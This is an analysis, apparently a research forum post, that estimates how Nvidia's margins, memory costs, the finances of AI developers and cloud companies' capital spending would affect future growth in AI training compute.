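In romeo's long-run forecast of 1.4x a year, 1.07x a year came from Nvidia's falling margin. With the 1.49x gain that today's data centre costs allow, that contribution shrinks to 1.02x a year, and the forecast falls to 1.34x. After 20 years, a flat budget would buy 2.7 times less compute than romeo expected. Nvidia's margin could not make up the difference, but other costs might if they fell faster.

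### Companies that already have part of the gain

Companies that design their own chips, such as Google with its TPUs and Amazon with Trainium, already avoid much of Nvidia's margin. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues called Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus and Google's Gemini 3 the two best models in the world, and most of the computing behind both ran on these chips. Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, according to The Decoder.

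SemiAnalysis estimates, according to The Decoder, that the total cost of owning and running a TPUv7 is about 44% lower for Google than that of a comparable Nvidia GB200 system. The two have nearly the same peak speed, so Google gets about 1.8 times as much compute per dollar. That is more than the 1.49x from removing Nvidia's gross profit, so some of Google's advantage probably comes from cheaper design as well as from avoiding Nvidia's margin. The 1.8x and 1.49x figures are not strictly comparable, because the first includes running costs and the second covers construction.

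A developer that trains on its own chips would gain little if Nvidia cut its prices. Nesov made this point about Google when he warned against basing the argument on chip margins. Google has already had this one-time gain, and the compute used for its current models includes it.

Anthropic, by contrast, rents or buys its TPUs from Google. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's own cost at about $1.03 an hour per chip, but outside customers pay more because their price includes the seller's margin. That margin could also fall in a slump, making TPUs cheaper for Anthropic.

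Outside buyers of TPUs may already be getting better value than Nvidia's customers. In a test by SemiAnalysis, TPUv7 chips delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. But the test measured the cost of running finished models, and the advantage in training could be larger or smaller.

Competition from TPUs may also have lowered what some of Nvidia's customers pay. The Decoder reports that OpenAI saved 30% on Nvidia chips just because TPUs exist. If so, OpenAI has already saved about as much, at least on chips, as the later forum reply expected from the whole margin collapse. Yet Nvidia's gross margin rose by 1.4 percentage points in the year to October 2026. Either few customers got such savings, or most of the savings came in a form other than lower chip prices.

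### When the profit moves to memory makers

A lower margin at Nvidia helps buyers only if chip prices fall. If Nvidia's costs rise instead, the margin shrinks and compute gets no cheaper.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that the company is honouring existing orders at the agreed prices while its components become more expensive. On expected revenue of $130 billion, roughly $4 billion that would have been profit would go to higher costs instead. Nvidia plans new prices for the following year to recover some of that money, so buyers could pay more just after its margin has fallen.

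Memory accounts for much of the rising cost. Across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI estimates that memory grew from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic chips stayed near 13–14%. The four companies' spending on this memory rose from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Epoch AI, 2026).

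Some of that increase paid for more memory. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of a faster type, compared with 80 in an H100. But component prices are also rising. By the same account, Meta raised its 2026 capital spending plan by $10 billion, citing these higher prices, and Microsoft's planned $190 billion includes about $25 billion to cover them. That is 13% of Microsoft's budget, and it adds no computing capacity. If compute grows 1.4x a year, a 13% loss sets it back about five months.

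Such a shift would reduce the possible gain. Suppose the price of the B200's memory doubled from $2,900 to $5,800 while the chip still sold for $32,000. The chip's production cost would rise from $6,400 to $9,300, and Nvidia's margin on it would fall from 80% to 71%. Removing that whole margin would then cut the chip's price by a factor of 3.4 instead of five.

The rest of the gain would depend on memory makers cutting their prices too, which they might do in a slump because they would face the same weak demand. But at Epoch AI's original prices, memory is only about 9% of a B200's price, or about 4% of the cost of a data centre, so even free memory would add little to the saving from Nvidia's margin. After a doubling in price, memory would be about 8% of the data centre's cost, still much less than Nvidia's gross profit.

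A new chip that is twice as fast as the last one doubles price-performance only if it sells for the same price. While buyers compete for every chip, suppliers can charge more for the extra speed and keep part of the gain. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) ask in *AI Value Capture* whether the benefits of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, go to users, cloud companies, AI developers, memory makers or chip designers.

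### Making fewer chips instead of cheaper ones

A chip designer with falling orders can also make fewer chips and hold its price. How easily Nvidia could do this depends on how much it has already promised to buy.

At the end of October 2026, Nvidia had committed to buying $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. About $69 billion of this falls due by January 2027, $203 billion in the following year, $92 billion in the year after that and $26 billion later. If demand collapsed in 2027, Nvidia would be paying for parts for far more chips than it could sell at today's prices. Much of that cost would be unavoidable, so Nvidia would do better to sell the chips cheaply than to leave the parts unused. Prices could drop sharply, even below the full cost of production.

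A sudden crash is more likely than a gradual plateau to make compute much cheaper. In a plateau, Nvidia would see orders weaken, sign fewer new contracts and let the old ones run out. It could then keep supply tight and its margin high for years. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov doubted that funding could keep growing at its current pace beyond about 2029. Almost all of Nvidia's present commitments will have ended by then, but it will probably have signed others, and the size of those would matter more than the size of today's.

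Nvidia can also keep its customers buying without lowering its prices by helping them borrow. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, including $105 billion of credit support for a data centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Such support can let customers buy more chips without changing Nvidia's reported gross margin. In a crash, though, Nvidia might have to pay the debts it has guaranteed just as its sales were falling.

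### If the gain comes early

The commenter who gave the 30–60% range expected most of Nvidia's margin to disappear before 2030. They also predicted that price-performance would improve unusually fast over those years, partly because spending on chip research would start to produce results.

A gain that arrived before funding levelled off would make the later slowdown look sharper. If the 1.49x gain had fully arrived by 2028, compute would have grown about 3.8x a year from 2022, instead of 3.55x, before slowing to 1.4x. On the logarithmic measure, that is a slowdown of about 4x instead of 3.7x. With the 2.6x gain from the H100 example, growth before 2028 would have been almost 4.2x a year, and the slowdown about 4.2x.

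Developers would still be better off with the early gain, because they would have more compute in every later year. But Nvidia forecasts a gross margin of 72–73% through January 2028, so such an early collapse looks unlikely. If the forecast is right, most of the possible gain will still be available when spending levels off.

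## OpenAI and Anthropic: how their margins feed the training budget

An AI developer pays for training out of what it earns after the cost of serving users, and out of money from investors and lenders. In a given year,

budget = gross margin × revenue + outside funding

The budget also covers salaries, marketing and much else, so only a share of it goes to training compute. If that share stays fixed, training compute rises and falls with the budget.

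Suppose a developer has revenue of $60 billion and a margin of 60%, and raises $30 billion. Its budget is $36 billion + $30 billion = $66 billion. Then a price war cuts the margin to 20% and worries investors, who put in only $10 billion. The budget falls to $12 billion + $10 billion = $22 billion, a third of its original size. Using the earlier formula for time lost, a threefold drop sets training compute back about ten months if it normally grows 3.55x a year, and three and a quarter years if it grows 1.4x.

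Either change alone would cut the training budget much less. The lower margin by itself would leave $42 billion, and the lower funding by itself would leave $46 billion. But margin and funding are likely to fall together, because investors are paying for the margin they expect later. At a 20% margin and $10 billion of funding, revenue would have to reach $280 billion, almost five times its old level, to restore the $66 billion budget.

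### What the two companies earn and lose

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, so most of its figures come from a prospectus. A US prospectus must include audited annual accounts, but the 2026 figures are unaudited, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June and has not set a date. OpenAI's figures mostly come from journalists who have seen investor documents or spoken to unnamed people. The exception is an audited statement for 2025, which Ed Zitron reported from a leak and the *Financial Times* verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

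| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion, prospectus | $13.1 billion, audited but leaked |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $8.1 billion, prospectus | $20.9 billion, audited but leaked |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion, unaudited | $10 billion, press reports |
| Operating loss, July–September 2026 | $0.6 billion, unaudited | $13.5 billion, press report |
| Adjusted operating margin, same quarter | 15%, company-stated | −109%, investor documents |
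| Gross margin | 85% in the first half of 2026, calculated from unaudited figures | Not published |
| Cash flow, 2026 | About +$6.5 billion from operations in nine months | −$45 billion expected for the year, unnamed sources |
| Compute commitments | $895 billion, prospectus | About $750 billion, press report |

OpenAI's quarterly revenue and adjusted margin come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Its adjusted loss was $10.9 billion. The larger loss figure, $13.5 billion, comes from the *Financial Times*, as cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), and probably includes costs that the adjusted loss leaves out. Anthropic's adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations.

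The revenue figures are not quite comparable either, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, against an operating loss of $0.7 billion. Almost all of the difference is an accounting charge, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and the value of what it owed the holders rose with its valuation. The charge used no cash, so it does not affect the training budget.

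### Who pays for the research

Anthropic's customers now pay for its training compute. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.4 billion serving customers who brought in $16.3 billion, which gives the 85% margin reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Including free users, who cost up to $640 million more, could lower that margin to about 81%. After marketing and fees to cloud partners, Anthropic kept 66% of its revenue, or $10.8 billion. That was almost twice what it spent on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude, which came to at least $5.9 billion.

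By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Outside funding has therefore paid for little of its recent research, so the margin matters a great deal in the budget equation. At the third quarter's revenue pace of $68 billion a year, a fall of ten percentage points in gross margin would cost the company $6.8 billion a year.

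OpenAI still depends on outside money for more than half of its spending. It expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and will burn $45 billion, for total cash spending of about $80 billion. If it could spend only its revenue and made all the cuts in compute, its compute spending this year would fall tenfold, from the $50 billion that Brockman said it would spend to $5 billion. That drop is much larger than the one in the invented example.

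A cash reserve delays such a drop. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* story republished by Hindustan Times. The company expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). At that pace, the reserve would last until about late 2029, even without new investment.

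But the plan for 2027 assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion. If revenue stayed at its current pace of $50 billion a year and spending went ahead as planned, OpenAI would burn $95 billion in 2027, and the reserve would run out in early 2028. The company would surely cut its spending before then, and serving fewer users than planned would also save some money. Its forecasts of cash burn have been unreliable. The $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026 is roughly 80% more than it forecast earlier, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

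### What could push the margins down

Price competition has already begun. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively, and that in October it launched GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two other models in its range.

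A price cut lowers the margin only if costs don't fall with it. Anthropic says that the lower price and better efficiency of its Opus 5.5 model together cut customers' costs per task by about 40%, and that the company preserved its margins.

An 85% margin also leaves room for large price cuts. Serving costs take $15 of every $100 of revenue, so if costs stayed the same, prices would have to fall 81% to bring the margin down to the example's 20%. At those prices, Anthropic would need to sell more than five times as much to maintain its revenue. If customers bought no more than before, both the margin and the revenue in the budget equation would collapse.

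Open models are one way prices could fall that far. Anyone can download and run them, so the companies that host them compete and can charge little more than the cost of computing. A developer that keeps its model private can charge extra only to the extent that its model is better. Distillation, in which other developers train their own systems on a model's outputs, narrows that lead. Anthropic is trying to limit distillation but also earns money from it. Its prospectus does not disclose how much, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

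Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, more because of higher compute costs than price cuts. Demand exceeded the capacity the company had ordered years ahead, so it rented more at short notice. This short-term compute accounted for $5 billion of the quarter's $10 billion compute bill and, according to the prospectus, was priced well above comparable long-term capacity. A slump in demand would therefore relieve this pressure on the margin. Rents may already be easing, since The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates in December.

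Weak demand would also squeeze margins, because Anthropic has promised to pay for its long-term compute whether or not customers need it. Those customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due within 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace, so if revenue stopped growing now, compute would use up all of it.

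### When a lower margin slows growth

The one-time drop from a lower margin turns into slower growth if weaker models then bring in fewer new customers.

Suppose a company's revenue would have doubled every year, but grows only 1.5x a year because its models get less training. The money it earns for research then shrinks by another quarter each year relative to its old path. After three years, this adds a 2.4x gap to the original drop.

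OpenAI's autumn sales suggest that revenue responds quickly to the quality of the latest model. Sales surged after the release of GPT-6 in September. GPT-6.2 then had what the *Journal* called a "lackluster debut", and annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier. This was nearly 20% below the company's own outlook, according to an unnamed source. The episode supports the link from weak models to slow sales, but not the link from limited training compute to weak models, because nobody has suggested that a lack of compute was why GPT-6.2 disappointed.

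The size of this effect depends on whether rivals also cut training. A single company that cut its training would lose customers to competitors with better models. If all of them cut at once because they had all lost funding, none would fall behind, and revenue might keep growing as businesses found more uses for existing models. An industry-wide shock would then slow revenue growth less than a shock to one company, even though it would reduce total training compute more.

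### Cutting research to restore profit

Anthropic's accounts support the common argument that the two companies lose money only because of research. OnlyCFO (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, calculates that moving half of the research budget into the cost of sales would lower the gross margin for the first half of 2026 to about 55.5%. That implies a research budget of about $9.7 billion. Without that spending, Anthropic's operating loss of $0.7 billion would have been a profit of $9 billion, or 55% of revenue. OpenAI does not publish the figures needed for a similar calculation.

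Anthropic could probably survive a funding shortage, but it would do so by using less compute for training.

The profit might not last long either. Models released in the six months to the end of September brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. OnlyCFO concludes that much of the research spending is a cost of staying in business, so it doubts that the 85% margin can be compared with those of ordinary software companies, which can sell a product for years. However, the 80% figure overstates how much revenue Anthropic would lose by pausing new releases, because many customers who switched to the new models would have kept paying for the old ones.

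Cutting research would also save less money at first than it seems to. Most of what Anthropic spends on research goes on compute, and it cannot cancel most of its large contracts unless the supplier breaks them. The main exception is a deal to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can cancel that contract on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027. It makes up about $37 billion of the $103 billion a year that Tom's Hardware estimates for Anthropic's five largest deals with stated amounts. Anthropic could therefore shed more than a third of that bill fairly quickly, but it has to pay for the rest whether or not it uses the compute.

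Training on compute that a company has already paid for costs almost nothing extra. Anthropic runs all its compute as one pool for training, research and serving, so if customers left, the chips that had served them could train the next model. A slump in sales could therefore raise training compute in the short run. The gain would be limited because research and internal use already took at least 66% of the pool in the first half of 2026, so taking over the rest would multiply the compute for those uses by 1.5 at most. Training compute would fall later, as contracts expired and Anthropic signed smaller ones.

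OpenAI has begun to favour quicker returns. In early December Brockman told staff in a memo that most projects should aim to pay off within about six months, NTV reports, citing Bloomberg. The memo, as reported, does not mention training runs, but a rule like that makes it harder to justify research that takes years to produce results.

### How fast a profit-seeking developer would scale

So far, the training budget has been all the money the company could get. But a developer that cared only about profit might not want to spend all of it on training. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) work out how fast training spending could grow before it stopped being worthwhile.

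Their model has one developer with no competitors. It chooses the size of its model, n, the amount of training data, d, and the number of tokens it sells, t (a token is a short piece of text, the unit in which developers charge). Each customer has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them, so a better model finds more buyers and commands a higher price. Quality depends on size and data together, and increasing only one of them brings no improvement. Training takes about 6nd operations and serving takes 2nt. If a dollar buys E operations, profit is

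profit = price × t − (6nd + 2nt) / E

The return on training depends on how much more customers will pay for better models, which the paper represents with a parameter γ. At γ = −1, the highest price customers will pay rises linearly with quality. At γ = 0, it rises with the logarithm of quality, so each doubling in quality adds the same amount to the price. Hao and Merrill treat γ = 0 as a reasonable default, with a lot of uncertainty.

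Training spending can then grow for two reasons: hardware gets cheaper (1.37x more operations per dollar each year, in the figures they take from Epoch AI) and training methods get more efficient (3x a year). The model gives these upper bounds on profitable growth in training spending:

| Response of price to quality | Hardware keeps improving | Hardware stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (γ = −1) | 7.59x a year | 4.66x a year |
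| Logarithmic (γ = 0) | 4.11x a year | 3x a year |

Hao and Merrill compare these bounds with the growth of training compute, about 5x a year. They conclude that this pace is too fast to be profitable at γ = 0 and becomes profitable only below about γ = −0.77, where value to customers rises almost linearly with quality. If hardware stopped improving, 5x would exceed the highest bound.

The first conclusion is wrong because the bounds are growth rates for spending, while 5x is a growth rate for operations. As long as a dollar buys 1.37x as much compute each year, 5x growth in compute needs only 3.65x growth in spending, which is below both bounds in the first column.

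The finding about stalled hardware is sounder, because dollars and operations then grow at the same rate. To keep compute growing 5x a year, a developer would have to spend 5x more each year, which is only slightly above the 4.66x bound. The paper's formula gives 4.8x instead of 4.66x (and 8.6x instead of 7.59x) when the exponent linking model size to quality is set to the paper's own value of 0.3. If spending kept growing 3.65x a year after hardware stalled, it would stay under the generous bound but exceed the 3x one.

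In this model, if hardware stops improving (γ = 0), the bound on training compute growth falls from about 5.6x a year (4.11 × 1.37) to 3x, because a dollar no longer buys more compute each year and the developer has less reason to increase its spending. The forum projections included only the first effect.

The same reasoning applies to a collapse in chip margins, which works like a one-time jump in E. At γ = 0, the bound on spending rises in proportion to E. If Nvidia gave up its gross profit, a fixed budget would buy 1.49x as much compute. The bound on spending would also rise 1.49x, so compute could rise 2.2x. This holds only while developers have enough data. In the version of the model where data has run out, cheaper compute lowers optimal spending by the same factor, so the developer trains the same model for less.

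The main reason for caution is that Hao and Merrill assume a monopoly. A monopolist keeps the profit from a better model, whereas a developer in a price war passes much of it on to customers and so has less reason to train. But that developer may also have to keep training at a loss to hold on to its customers. Hao and Merrill leave competition to later work and omit the possibility that AI speeds up its own improvement. Their results are upper limits, so growth below the limit may still be unprofitable.

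### The 2026 record

Developer margins have risen since 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reports that Anthropic's gross margin was −94% in 2024 and that in November 2025 the company hoped to reach 77% by 2028. The margin reached 85% in the first half of 2026. The November 2025 forecast also put 2026 revenue at $15.2 billion, but Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in nine months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Compute spending over those months rose 329% from a year earlier.

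OpenAI's losses have grown in dollars but shrunk relative to its revenue. It lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and about $1.35 in the third quarter of 2026, using the larger of the two reported losses. Its adjusted margin also improved in a quarter of aggressive price cuts, because revenue grew by almost half while the loss grew by only 8%.

A collapse in margins therefore cannot explain any change in training compute so far. Revenue growth does look weaker in the later months of the year than in the first half. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, though the third-quarter rate would still more than quadruple revenue in a year if it continued. OpenAI's annualised revenue has not grown since September, as far as outsiders can tell.

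Outside funding has become less certain, especially for OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) reports that OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had raised about $15 billion of that according to the *Financial Times*. The Information put the sum at $11 billion. Before Anthropic's listing, some investors lowered their valuation of the company from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The listing still raised $81 billion, the most ever.

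Some of the new money comes from the companies that sell Anthropic its computing. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC separately agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares once the listing went through, as Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026) reports. This links the two margins in a way the budget equation doesn't show. If chip margins collapsed, developers would get cheaper chips, but suppliers would have less profit to invest in developers.

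OpenAI's revenue target will be harder to meet in 2027 than in 2026. To take in $105 billion over the year, starting from an annualised $50 billion and growing steadily, it would have to reach an annualised rate of about $190 billion by December. If it falls well short, it will have to raise more outside money than the $40 billion it now plans to burn, or buy less compute.

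## Five cloud companies in 2026: when capital spending outruns cash flow

Most of the data centres that AI developers use belong to, or exist because of, five cloud companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. For years these companies paid for construction out of their own earnings. In 2026 their capital spending overtook the cash their businesses bring in, so further growth now also depends on lenders and shareholders.

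### The crossing

In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the five companies' capital spending and operating cash flow, the cash a company earns from its business before it invests. The figures came from company filings for the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so on these trends spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend in an earlier quarter moved that date by about a quarter in either direction.

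Capital spending overtook cash flow when expected. Murugaboopathy (2026) calculated in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* that the five companies had $556.9 billion in capital spending and $542.9 billion in cash flow in the first nine months of 2026. In the same period a year earlier, their cash flow exceeded capital spending by $143.5 billion. Cash flow rose 29%, faster than its trend, but capital spending doubled.

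Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) over the previous twelve months fell quickly. It was $1.2 billion in the first quarter, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026), and −$7.6 billion in the second, according to advertising.gr's *Amazon* (2026). By the third quarter it was −$42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026).

Capital spending exceeded cash flow at Alphabet and Meta earlier than Epoch AI's trends implied. The quarterly figures below come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a *Financial Times* article.

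| Company | Crossing on Epoch AI's trends | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Before June 2026 | Already negative in the year to May |
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

One quarter is weak evidence about a single company, because cash flow is seasonal and Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. The nine-month totals are more reliable.

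### Who covers the difference

The five companies first freed up cash by cutting share buybacks. Murugaboopathy found that their buybacks fell from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, which saved $68 billion in nine months. They can hardly repeat that saving, since Microsoft now makes nearly all the remaining buybacks.

New debt rose from 9% of capital spending in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026, according to FactSet (2026). Amazon alone raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter.

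The companies have also begun to sell shares. Alphabet arranged to raise $84.75 billion in June, although $40 billion of that mainly covers taxes on employees' share awards. *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI* (2026) reports that Meta plans to raise more, but $60 billion of it would come from a later programme whose terms are undecided. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which also agreed to buy Anthropic's shares, showed interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's shares.

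Most of the five can still borrow a lot. According to FactSet, every company except Oracle has total debt of no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk.

Most of what the companies have promised to pay is not counted as debt. By the middle of 2026 they had about $770 billion of adjusted debt and another $2.8 trillion of commitments mostly outside that figure, according to Moody's estimates in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). About $1 trillion of the commitments was for data centre leases that had not yet started.

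A rough projection helps estimate when outside money would become hard to find. Suppose capital spending and cash flow both start at $650 billion a year, close to the cash flow Moody's reports for the five companies and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company. If spending grows 70% a year and cash flow grows 23%, the annual gap is about $305 billion after one year and $895 billion after two.

The first gap looks manageable. JPMorgan's analysts expect AI companies to borrow $540–550 billion in 2027 through bonds, leveraged loans and securitised debt, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026). But they also think borrowing this much brings debt markets close to their limits. A gap of $895 billion would therefore require large share sales every year or much faster growth in cash flow.

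### Plans for 2027 and forecasts for 2028

In 2027, Amazon plans to spend well above this year's $220 billion, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026) reports that Moody's expects the five companies and CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion that year, and that it sees little risk of cuts because the companies have already committed much of the money.

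The forecasts differ on how fast spending will grow. Entext, a London research firm, expects about 25% and Goldman Sachs 50%, according to Bloomberg. TrendForce expects 60% across nine American and Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. JPMorgan expects spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion, but its figure covers the whole AI industry.

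Forecasts for 2028 are much lower. JPMorgan expects spending to level off, with the outlook for the next quarter "basically flat" in late 2027 or early 2028. Morgan Stanley expects growth in cloud companies' spending to fall to 12%, and Capital Economics expects AI investment to shrink by about 10%, according to *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026). These dates are at least a year earlier than the plateau in Nesov's latest comments.

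Such forecasts have been too low before. FactSet notes that analysts have repeatedly raised their estimates for 2026 and now expect growth to peak later than they first forecast. According to The Next Web, the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

### Whether the spending can earn its return

The economist Servaas Storm (2025) argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that companies will not recover the $5 trillion or more they plan to spend on data centres from 2026 to 2030. He expects customers to pay too little for services he considers modest, while Chinese competition lowers prices and the cost of running models grows faster than revenue. Companies would then have to borrow heavily against chips that may be obsolete within two or three years. He also expects shortages of labour, equipment and grid connections to delay construction,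 and he thinks larger models are already bringing diminishing returns.

This argument depends heavily on how long the chips last. FactSet estimates that computing equipment makes up about 60% of capital spending, so $1 trillion of spending includes about $600 billion of computing equipment. That equipment has to earn back about $109 billion a year, before interest and running costs, if it lasts five and a half years, and $240 billion a year if it lasts two and a half.

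Rental and second-hand prices so far support the longer lifetime. They have held up for Nvidia chips launched three to six years ago, according to FactSet, though partly because chips are in short supply. They would be least useful as a guide to chip values in a slump, when buyers could choose from plenty of old and new chips.

Demand in 2026 has also been stronger than Storm expected. In the third quarter, revenue grew 103% at Google's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 39% at Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS also had a $578 billion backlog of orders. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as the company installed it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). A Moody's analyst said the cloud companies would have invested more in 2026 if they could have bought enough memory.

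The companies' profits and reserves make a sudden stop in spending less likely. All five were increasingly profitable when Epoch AI examined them, and Amazon's operating margin reached a record 13.9% in the third quarter. Meta held $82 billion of cash and securities at the end of September, slightly more than its long-term debt. But profits are slow to reflect higher spending, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its lifetime. A company that doubles its spending this year will report most of the cost in later years.

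A more serious weakness in this reply is that much of the demand comes from the same few customers. FactSet names dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic as a risk across the group, and the two developers have promised to spend about $1.6 trillion on compute. If they could not pay, the cloud companies would lose revenue just as their own bills came due. Still, Storm's evidence doesn't show that the spending "must fail", and Anthropic's high margin contradicts his claim about running costs. But the 2026 results don't show that another $5 trillion will pay for itself either, because companies haven't built most of that capacity yet.

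Investors have become less patient. Alphabet's cloud revenue doubled, yet its shares fell 12.3% in a day, a loss of about $500 billion in market value.

### Growth at the speed of cash flow, or a single cut

If lenders and shareholders let capital spending grow only as fast as cash flow, spending would grow 1.23x a year. With price-performance improving 1.4x a year, the compute it buys would grow 1.23 × 1.4 = 1.72x a year. That would be a lasting slowdown from the 70% spending trend, on which compute purchases would grow 1.7 × 1.4 = 2.38x a year. The companies would be buying 2.6 times less compute than on that trend after three years, and five times less after five years.

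Borrowing raises that growth rate only while it keeps rising relative to cash flow. A company that always spends one and a half times its cash flow has more data centres than one that spends only its cash flow, but its spending still grows 23% a year. On recent trends, spending would climb from one to one and a half times cash flow in fifteen months, so debt can postpone the slowdown by a year or two.

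Faster growth in cash flow would help for longer. If cash flow kept growing 29% a year, as in the first nine months of 2026, compute purchases would grow 1.8x a year. Amazon projects that AWS will grow over 40% a year in both 2027 and 2028. If all five companies' cash flow grew that fast, purchases would grow almost 2x a year. This feedback from AI revenue to cash flow, which Epoch AI did not try to model, is the main reason the slowdown could be milder than the simple trends suggest.

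If the companies instead halve their spending once and then raise it 70% a year again, the cut delays them once, by about ten months. If the amount of compute they buy grows only 1.72x a year after the cut, the delay from the cut is fifteen months, in addition to the widening gap from slower growth.

| Spending in a year | Growth in spending | Growth in compute bought |
|---|---|---|
| Trend to early 2026 | +70% | 2.38x |
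| Limited to cash flow | +23% | 1.72x |
| Morgan Stanley, 2028 | +12% | 1.57x |
| JPMorgan, 2028 | About flat | 1.4x |
| Capital Economics, 2028 | About −10% | 1.26x |

Even in the most pessimistic of these forecasts, companies buy more compute in 2028 than in 2027 if price-performance keeps improving 1.4x a year. The forecasts cover only one year, so they can't show whether the loss would be a one-time drop.

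These rates describe all the compute that the companies buy, and the share that goes into training one frontier model can change.

### Why installed compute lags behind spending

Developers train on the compute stock, which includes the purchases of earlier years. If K is the value of the stock, I the yearly spending and δ the share of the stock that wears out each year, then

dK/dt = I − δK

When annual spending I grows at a steady logarithmic rate g and capital depreciates at rate δ, the capital stock K settles at I / (g + δ). Growth of 70% a year makes g = ln 1.7 = 0.53. With δ = 0.20, the stock is 1 / 0.73, or about 1.4 times annual spending. The ratio is low because most of the spending is recent.

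If spending stays at its present level, the stock keeps growing until annual wear equals annual purchases, which happens at I / δ, or five times annual spending. If spending halves and stays there, the stock still grows, towards 2.5 times the present annual spending.

| Years after the change | Spending grows 70% a year | Spending frozen | Spending halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
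| 1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 19 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Eventually | No limit | 5 | 2.5 |

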